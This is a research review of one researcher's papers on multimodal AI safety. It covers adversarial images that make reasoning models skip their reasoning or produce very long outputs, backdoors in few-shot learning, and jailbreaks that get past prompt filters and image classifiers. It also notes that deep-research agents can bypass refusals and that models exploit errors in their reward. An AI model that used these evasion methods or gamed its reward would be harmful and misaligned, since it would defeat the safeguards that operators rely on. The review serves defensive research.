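Models often answer hard questions better if they first reason step by step. *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024; Gu is corresponding author) examines whether this also protects them from altered images. The researchers gave MiniGPT-4, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5 multiple-choice questions from the datasets A-OKVQA (common-sense questions about photographs) and ScienceQA (school science). They kept only the questions each model answered correctly when it reasoned, so accuracy with reasoning was 100% before any attack.

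They compared three attacks, all with full access to the model. The answer attack pushes only the final letter away from the correct choice. The rationale attack also pushes the written reasoning away from the original. The stop-reasoning attack pushes the model to open with a standard answer phrase, so that it gives a wrong letter without reasoning, even though the prompt asks for it. The table shows accuracy under each attack.

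| Model and dataset | No reasoning: answer attack | Reasoning: answer attack | Reasoning: rationale attack | Reasoning: stop-reasoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (7B), A-OKVQA | 0.8% | 16.1% | 29.1% | 2.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B), ScienceQA | 1.2% | 31.5% | 44.4% | 11.2% |
| OpenFlamingo, A-OKVQA | 3.5% | 11.1% | 10.8% | 5.0% |
| OpenFlamingo, ScienceQA | 3.7% | 34.7% | 28.9% | 20.0% |
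| LLaVA-1.5, A-OKVQA | 0.7% | 36.2% | 21.9% | 12.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, ScienceQA | 1.1% | 57.0% | 49.3% | 22.4% |

Wang and colleagues call the protection from reasoning marginal. That is fair for OpenFlamingo on A-OKVQA, where reasoning raises accuracy under attack by less than eight points, but not for LLaVA on ScienceQA, where accuracy under the answer attack is 57% with reasoning and 1% without. The choice of questions favours reasoning, since OpenFlamingo answered only about 35% of its questions correctly without reasoning even before an attack. But LLaVA answered 83% of its ScienceQA questions correctly under the same conditions, so the choice of questions explains little of the difference reasoning made for LLaVA.

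Reasoning helps because the attack has to change more than one letter. When the answer attack succeeded, the written reasoning also changed in 84% of cases for OpenFlamingo, 98% for LLaVA and all cases for MiniGPT-4. This protection is limited because reasoning starts from what the model sees in the altered picture, and more reasoning doesn't help much if that first observation is wrong. In one example, the model took a panda's black eye patches for sunglasses and identified the animal as a monkey.

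The rationale attack was often no better than the answer attack, and on MiniGPT-4 it was clearly worse. The group inspected 100 cases for each model and found that the attack often changed incidental words but left the fact that decided the answer unchanged. Stopping the reasoning avoids this problem and was the most effective attack on reasoning in every test. Under this attack, MiniGPT-4 skipped its reasoning in about 95% of cases on A-OKVQA.

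The paper overstates its results in concluding that this attack eliminates the extra robustness. LLaVA still answered 22.4% of ScienceQA questions correctly, compared with 1.1% when it never reasoned. The 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 scored 30.9% on the same dataset when its reasoning was stopped, only slightly below the 33.8% it scored after the answer attack.

Some of the protection may also come from how the group ran the attacks. Generating a full answer at every step would have taken too long, so they refreshed the model's output only every ten steps. The search therefore often used outdated output, which matters more for reasoning several sentences long than for a one-letter answer. Gu had encountered a similar problem with capsule networks.

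Wang and colleagues report that trying to detect the attack by flagging answers without reasoning raises too many false alarms, because a simple image may not need reasoning. The models in the study were prompted to reason, after extra training in LLaVA's case. Current reasoning models have had far more training in reasoning, so the study's results on how much reasoning protects a model and how well the attack works don't apply directly to them.

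### Images that make a model talk too much

An altered image can also do damage by making a model's answer longer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, until it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. Each token takes time and electricity. In *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) optimised images to delay the end token. Gu is the third of seven authors.

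Their loss has three parts. The first lowers the probability of the end token at every position. The second makes the model less certain of each token, so that it departs from the short caption it would normally write. The third makes the model's internal vectors for the tokens more varied. BLIP-2's captions normally ran to about 9 tokens. The second part was the most effective on its own, producing 140 tokens, compared with 119 for the first and 104 for the third. All three together produced 227.

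The group tested four open models on 1,000 photographs from each of two datasets, limiting the change to each image to 8/255 and the output to 512 tokens. These are the averages for the MS-COCO photographs before and after the attack.

| Model | Tokens | Response time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 → 319 | 0.2 → 5.1 s | 10 → 407 J |
| BLIP-2 | 9 → 227 | 0.4 → 8.0 s | 16 → 322 J |
| InstructBLIP | 64 → 140 | 3.0 → 6.2 s | 152 → 316 J |
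| MiniGPT-4 | 45 → 321 | 10.4 → 67.1 s | 330 → 2,113 J |

Gao and colleagues report that the average answer length across the four models rose to 7.87 times the original on these photographs and 8.56 times on the other set. On MS-COCO, the increase ranged from about 2 times for InstructBLIP to 32 times for BLIP. Random noise had almost no effect, so the particular pattern matters. Even with a limit of 2/255, BLIP-2's captions grew to 92 tokens.

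The longer answers were also less accurate. On MS-COCO, the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture rose from 11% to 80% for BLIP and from 19% to 47% for MiniGPT-4.

The answer that used the most energy in the table took about 0.6 watt-hours, so a single request does little harm. Gao and colleagues compare the threat to denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker exhausts a service's resources. A service that only captions images could protect itself with a much lower length limit. A low limit is harder to set for a general assistant, because some legitimate questions need long answers.

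### Transfer to commercial models

The main results of all three attacks assume full access to the target model, which is why Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-4. To threaten commercial models, the images would have to work on models other than the ones they were computed on, and by 2024 the evidence for this was mixed. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes attacks computed on the open vision-language models CLIP and BLIP that also worked on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. Another group attacked Google's Bard using open image encoders. *OT-Attack* (2023), which Gu co-wrote, pairs varied versions of an image with its captions using optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two sets with the smallest total distance between them. It reports success against GPT-4 and Bing Chat.

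Many multimodal models take their image encoder from CLIP or a close relative, so an image that misleads the encoder can mislead any model attached to it. This probably explains part of why attacks transfer between models. Even so, the survey concludes that transfer across large multimodal models "is still very limited". That conclusion is based on attacks and models from 2023 and 2024. Companies have since replaced those models, so it is poor evidence about the risk to current ones.

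Later work gives reasons to distrust both alarming and reassuring results. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed hundreds of papers and found that the field still lacked a standard framework for evaluating transfer attacks, even on ordinary classifiers. They warn that this may bias comparisons between methods. Yu and colleagues made the same complaint three years earlier.

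*Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites Katzir and Elovici, who found in 2021 that it is rarely possible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example will fool an unseen model. This is more of an obstacle for an attacker who gets a single attempt than for one who can submit thousands of images unnoticed and may be content with a success rate of 1%.

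### Robustness after adaptation

Developers usually adapt a pretrained model to a task, which can change how well it handles imperfect inputs. *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu et al., 2023), on which Gu is joint first author, compares 11 adaptation methods. Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's parameters. Parameter-efficient methods train only a small number, such as those in small added layers (adapters) or in vectors placed in front of the input (soft prompts).

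This benchmark tests models on damaged inputs, with no attacker involved. The group damaged images in 96 ways, such as adding noise, blur or snow, and text in 87 ways, such as adding typing errors or dropping words. They measured relative robustness, the score on damaged inputs divided by the score on clean ones. The main tests used CLIP-BART, which joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model. The table shows its accuracy on clean questions and its relative robustness at the highest severity of damage, for two sets of questions about images.

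| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | Damaged images | Damaged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, full fine-tuning | 66.8% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| VQAv2, single adapter | 65.4% | 85.8% | 77.6% |
| GQA, full fine-tuning | 55.0% | 89.2% | 66.9% |
| GQA, single adapter | 54.1% | 82.5% | 67.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that adapters can be more robust than full fine-tuning at a similar level of clean performance. Their results on damaged text from VQAv2 support this. Multiplying clean accuracy by relative robustness (the share of clean accuracy that remains after damage) gives an accuracy of about 50.7% for the adapter and 49.2% for full fine-tuning. On damaged images from the same dataset, the fully fine-tuned model still answers slightly more questions correctly, 56.6% against 56.0%, and the adapter has higher relative robustness only because its clean accuracy was lower. More adaptation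 data often reduced relative robustness, but it also raised clean accuracy, so a lower ratio does not necessarily mean more mistakes.

Damaged text hurt the models more than damaged images did, and errors in single characters hurt most. Many of the questions evidently don't require the picture, which may explain the difference. When the group replaced every picture with a blank white one, the models kept more than half of their performance with undamaged inputs on all three datasets that include text.

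Prompts are the lightest way to adapt a model. Gu is first author of *A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering on Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2023), and he worked with colleagues at Google on making prompts more robust in *Towards Robust Prompts on Vision-Language Models* (2023). In the benchmark, soft prompts reached only 44.0% to 46.8% accuracy on VQAv2, even on clean questions. Longer soft prompts raised accuracy but did not reliably improve relative robustness.

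*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023), by Hua, Gu and colleagues, argues that an adapted model's robustness to deliberate attacks also depends on its initialization, the parameter values from which training on the new task begins. Gu's slides list this paper and the one on verbose images under identifying new risks.

An attacker can also tamper with the data used to adapt a model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* (2024), which Gu also co-wrote, examines this threat when a classifier has only a few examples to learn from. It applies six known backdoor attacks, at several poisoning rates, to a task with five classes and five training images per class. One poisoned image makes up 4% of those 25 images. The victim could also look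 through all 25, so a visible trigger would be much easier to find than in a dataset of a million pictures.

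## What generative models should and should not produce

A model that generates text or images can do harm even when nobody attacks it. In *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024), Gu asks what such a model should and should not produce. He is the sole author, and the survey is the fullest statement of his views. He sets out five requirements and applies each to both text and images.

| Requirement | Failure in text | Failure in an image |
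|---|---|---|
| Be truthful | A chatbot says that a North American bird lives in the United Kingdom | The picture contains objects the prompt didn't mention |
| Don't be toxic | An answer repeats a stereotype about a religion | The prompt "a gorgeous woman" produces a nude |
| Refuse harmful instructions | A model explains how to build a bomb after someone adds adversarial text to the question | A prompt with no blocked words produces a picture the developer meant to forbid |
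| Don't reveal training data | A model prints someone's social security number | A generator reproduces a photograph it was trained on |
| Be identifiable as generated | A student hands in a generated essay as their own | A generated picture passes for a photograph |

Gu defines truthfulness differently for text and images. Generated text is untruthful if it contradicts known facts or departs from the source or the user's instructions, while he counts an image as untruthful only if it doesn't match the prompt. Such mismatches are common. In one study he cites, only about 22% of generated images correctly showed the simple relation or action in the prompt. But a picture of an event that never happened would still count as truthful if it matched its prompt, and viewers would have to rely on a label or watermark to know that AI made it.

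Avoiding toxic content and refusing harmful instructions are separate requirements because a model can produce a stereotype or a nude image that nobody requested. But the boundary isn't sharp. Gu discusses the "gorgeous woman" prompt under jailbreaks, although it contains no harmful instruction.

Meeting one requirement can also make another harder to meet. Gu notes that training a model to match human preferences can make it less accurate, because the training tends to favour flattering answers over true ones. Differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits the influence of any single example, protects the training data but makes generated images considerably worse. Watermarks can identify generated text, for instance by making the model favour a secret set of words that software can later count. Without a watermark, detectors have to look for traces the model leaves by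 accident. Paraphrasing defeats many of these detectors, and some are biased against non-native English writers.

Gu says the list is not comprehensive and that he chose five requirements important to both researchers and companies. The largest omission is the possibility that a model pursues goals of its own. He comes closest to this when he remarks that language models can exploit errors in the reward used to train them. Even his discussion of artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can do any intellectual task a person can, deals with mistakes, bias, attacks, privacy and copyright. This scope is defensible for a survey of generated content, but a model could meet all five requirements while working towards an aim its developers never intended.

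### Gu's views on future systems

Gu argues that existing safeguards will not be enough. Classifiers that detect harmful output are practical, but he thinks they are not robust to adversarial inputs and cannot recognise new kinds of harm. They also add computation to every output. He therefore wants developers to train human values into image generators, as they already do with language models. Image generators have had some training on human preferences, but in his view it mostly rewards image quality and matching the prompt, and largely ignores toxicity.

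Gu also objects that current alignment methods assume fixed human values. Norms change, and the same person can mean different things by the same instruction at different times. He calls for models that adapt but proposes no method, and he doesn't discuss who should decide that a norm has changed.

Robots controlled by a language model inherit its weaknesses. Gu expects attackers to target a robot's perception, its decisions and the modules that carry out its actions, with physical consequences. He has a similar worry about systems in which one model divides a task among several others and combines their results. Attackers might manipulate how the task is divided, or mislead one agent's perception, disrupting its coordination with the rest.

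These were conjectures in 2024, but two later studies that Gu co-wrote support much of what he said about agents. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) found that an attacker who knows only one agent in a group can craft inputs that mislead the group's joint decision. *Deep Research Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) examined agents that plan a search, read sources and write a report. These agents could produce detailed reports in response to harmful requests that the underlying language model refused when asked directly. Refusals trained into a model evidently don't always hold when a developer builds an agent around it. In both studies the harm starts with a person who misuses the system, so they don't add to what the survey said about agents' own goals.

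*Safety at Scale* (2025), a broader survey that Gu co-wrote, classifies threats by type of model and type of attack. Its categories include adversarial examples, poisoned training data, backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injection, the extraction of data or models, and threats specific to agents. The verbose images belong to another category, attacks that waste energy and time. This scheme is more useful for defending a particular system, while the five requirements describe what users and the public should be able to expect.

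### Checking the prompt

An image generator usually has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those vectors. Developers can check the prompt before generation, steer the diffusion model while it works, or check the finished picture, and Gu has worked on all three.

Checking prompts against a word list takes the least computation, but users can evade it with a synonym. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) also uses a list but compares meanings instead of spellings. Gu is the third of six authors.

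They first had a language model write prompts around 578 harmful concepts. For "murder", one prompt might be "a man gets murdered". The language model then removed the harm but kept the rest of the prompt, giving "a man gets kissed". Next, the researchers trained a small network on top of the generator's text encoder. It uses attention to pick out the words in a prompt related to a given concept, then produces one vector for the concept and one for the prompt. Training pulls the vectors for "murder" and "a man gets murdered" together and pushes the vector for "a man gets kissed" away.

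In use, the system compares the prompt p with every concept c on the list and blocks it if

D(h_c, h_p) < γ for any c

Here h_c and h_p are the two vectors, with h_p recomputed for each concept. D is the cosine distance, which is small when two vectors point in similar directions, and γ is a threshold.

An operator can add concepts to the list without retraining. The researchers tested this with 145 concepts that had not appeared in training. The table shows the share of prompts each method classified correctly as safe or unsafe. Guessing would score about 50%.

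| Method | Concept named | Synonym used | Adversarial text used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Language model | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

The word list does slightly better than Latent Guard when the prompt names the concept and is useless otherwise. The language model does better on adversarial text, and it was a small "uncensored" model with 7 billion parameters, so a stronger one might well have done best overall. Latent Guard's clearest advantage is speed, as it adds about a millisecond per prompt while the language model took 0.38 seconds.

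The harmless rewrites were essential. Liu and colleagues measured how often the system ranked a random unsafe prompt as more dangerous than a random safe one. When they trained it without the rewrites, this figure fell from 91% to 61% on prompts that used synonyms of the training concepts.

Results were weaker on prompts from other sources. Latent Guard correctly classified 79.4% of prompts in one public dataset and 70.1% in another. With only a tenth of the concepts on its list, these scores fell to 54.8% and 56.1%, so the system depends heavily on someone listing the right concepts in advance.

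On the first of these datasets, the share of inappropriate images from the generator Stable Diffusion fell from 47.1% to 2.9%. This result also looks better than it is, because the researchers replaced the output of each blocked prompt with a blank image. A filter that blocked every request would therefore score close to zero on this measure.

The adversarial text in these tests targeted the text encoder rather than Latent Guard itself, whereas Gu's group had tailored an attack to capsule networks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the published weights could tailor an attack to Latent Guard. They recommend using Latent Guard after a word list and before other safeguards.

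### Steering the generator

A prompt filter doesn't help when an innocent prompt produces a biased or sexual picture. In *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) instead changed what happens inside the diffusion model. Gu is the last and corresponding author of the paper, which appeared at CVPR 2024.

At each step, the diffusion model passes its data through a narrow middle layer, whose values h summarise the content of the picture. Other researchers had already shown that adding a suitable vector to h can change one attribute, for example by putting a smile on a face. But it was still hard to find the vector for a chosen concept without labelled pictures or a separate classifier.

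Li and colleagues had the model generate 1,000 pictures from a prompt such as "a photo of a woman". They added noise ε to these pictures and had the same model, with its parameters fixed, predict that noise. This time the prompt was only "a photo of a person", but the model also received an extra vector c, added to h. They adjusted c to

minimise the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, "a photo of a person", c)‖²

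Here x_t is the noisy picture at step t and ε_θ is the model's prediction. All the pictures show women, but the shorter prompt omits this. The error falls most if c supplies the missing information, so c comes to represent "woman".

The researchers add the vector to h at every step of generating a new picture. To get a fair mix of male and female doctors, the system picks the "man" or "woman" vector with equal probability for each picture. For safety, the researchers generated pictures with an instruction to avoid sexual content, then left out that instruction while learning c, which gave them an "anti-sexual" vector. This worked better than learning a "sexual" vector and subtracting it.

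They tested bias on 36 professions, with 150 images of each. The measure is 0 when all groups appear equally often and 1 when every image shows the same group. UCE, an earlier method, edits how the model interprets particular words.

| Test | Stable Diffusion | UCE | Learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gender, with "successful" in the prompt | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
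| Race | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Race, with "successful" in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

For gender, a score of 0.68 means the more common gender appeared in 84% of pictures on average, and 0.17 means about 59%. The advantage over UCE is small unless the prompt includes "successful", a word that tends to produce men and that UCE had not been adjusted for. With the learned vectors, secretaries still scored 0.36. CLIP classified the pictures using only two genders and three races, so its errors affect all these scores. An operator can change the equal split to other proportions without retraining the generator, which partly provides the adaptability Gu asks for.

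The results on harmful content are less impressive. On 4,703 prompts known to produce inappropriate pictures, the vectors reduced the share of such pictures from 41% to 27%. Adding them to Safe Latent Diffusion, an existing method that steers generation away from unsafe concepts, reduced the share from 20% to 16%. In practice, the method works best for harms with a recognisable look. Li and colleagues had trouble finding a single vector for "safety", and vectors for abstract concepts such as "hate" made the pictures safer but reduced their quality, so the final version uses only "anti-sexual" and "anti-violence".

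It also helps with a problem Gu raises in his survey: models may not follow a user's request for safe content. Stable Diffusion handles negation poorly and may produce violent images when a prompt includes "no violence". On a set of such prompts, adding the relevant vector reduced the share of violent images from 45.5% to 32.0%.

### Checking the finished picture

Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldGemma 2*, describe a Google model that classifies images after generation, or before a multimodal model reads them. Gu is listed as a contributor, though not a core one. The model has 4 billion parameters and takes an image together with a written policy, such as a ban on gratuitous violence. It judges whether the image violates the policy, and the operator gets a score:

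score = (e^(Y/T) + α) / (e^(Y/T) + e^(N/T) + 2α)

Y and N are the log-likelihoods the model assigns to "Yes" and "No", and T and α control how close the scores come to 0 or 1. An operator who would rather block a harmless picture than miss a violation can choose a lower cut-off.

The team trained the model on about 10,000 generated images for each of three policies and 120,000 real ones from the web. Another Google model, Gemini 2 Flash, labelled the images, which avoided most of the human work. The table gives F1 scores on Google's own test set, which has about 500 images per policy. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged images that violate the policy) and recall (the share of violations that the model flags).

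| Policy | ShieldGemma 2 | GPT-4o mini | Gemma 3 | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.6% | 80.3% | 82.5% | 80.0% |
| Dangerous content | 93.7% | 91.0% | 84.2% | 85.8% |
| Violence and gore | 85.0% | 57.3% | 80.1% | 57.0% |

GPT-4o mini caught every violent image, but only 40.2% of the images it flagged broke Google's rule, compared with 80.3% for ShieldGemma 2. ShieldGemma 2 had an advantage because its training used the same policies and similar generated images.

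On 603 images from an outside dataset, which the team relabelled to fit Google's policies, its F1 for sexual content was only 64.2%. That was still higher than the other models' scores, and part of the drop may come from the relabelling, which left fewer violations to find. The drop fits Gu's complaint that detectors generalise poorly. For dangerous content, the model wrongly flagged 11.3% of harmless images, compared with 7.7% for GPT-4o mini and 6.2% for Gemma 3, which it was built from, but it also missed fewer violations.

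Operators can write their own policies, but the team trained the model specifically for only three. It also judges one image at a time, without any surrounding conversation. Citing MM-SafetyBench, Zeng and colleagues note that words written in a harmless-looking picture can make it unsafe, a problem they place outside the model's scope.

### Harmless pictures with harmless words

In *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested whether generators would make pictures that combine a harmless image with harmless text to produce something harmful. For example, a picture of a cleaning product with a sign that reads "free drinks" could get someone poisoned. Gu is the last author of the paper, which appeared at ACL 2025.

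GPT-4 wrote the prompts, each describing a scene and the words on a sign in it. The researchers removed any prompt in which the scene or the words were unsafe on their own and kept the most harmful tenth of the rest. This left 1,400 prompts covering hate speech, physical harm, fraud and pornography. The researchers tested nine generators on these prompts and used GPT-4o to judge the results.

All nine generators produced unsafe pictures, at rates from 7.4% to 69.1%. DALL·E 3, OpenAI's commercial generator, reached 68.2%. OpenAI's filter blocked about 23% of its pictures, and the 68.2% counts only those that got through, so roughly half of all attempts succeeded. The older DALL·E 2 reached 25.1%.

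The differences seem to come mainly from how well each model renders text. DALL·E 3 was the best at producing legible signs, and the open models with the highest rates were also among the better ones at lettering. Safe Latent Diffusion had the lowest rate, which Liu, Lai and colleagues attribute mainly to its poor lettering rather than its safety method. Like the models in MM-SafetyBench that were safe by accident, such a generator may become more dangerous as its lettering improves.

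The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4o agreed with human labels on only 74.3% of 482 pictures and called about 24% of the safe ones unsafe. If it had made that mistake equally often for every generator, none could have scored as low as 7.4%, so its errors must vary by generator. Comparisons between models with similar scores mean little, but the gap between Safe Latent Diffusion and DALL·E 3 is too large to dismiss.

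Common filters also failed against these prompts and pictures. The researchers tried word lists from commercial services, OpenAI's moderation tool, language models and image classifiers. Some of these can recognise a harmful prompt or picture, but here the harm depends on how the scene and the words relate. Latent Guard would probably miss many of these prompts too, because it looks for one listed concept at a time. An "anti-violence" vector has a similar weakness, since the scene may contain no violence to remove.
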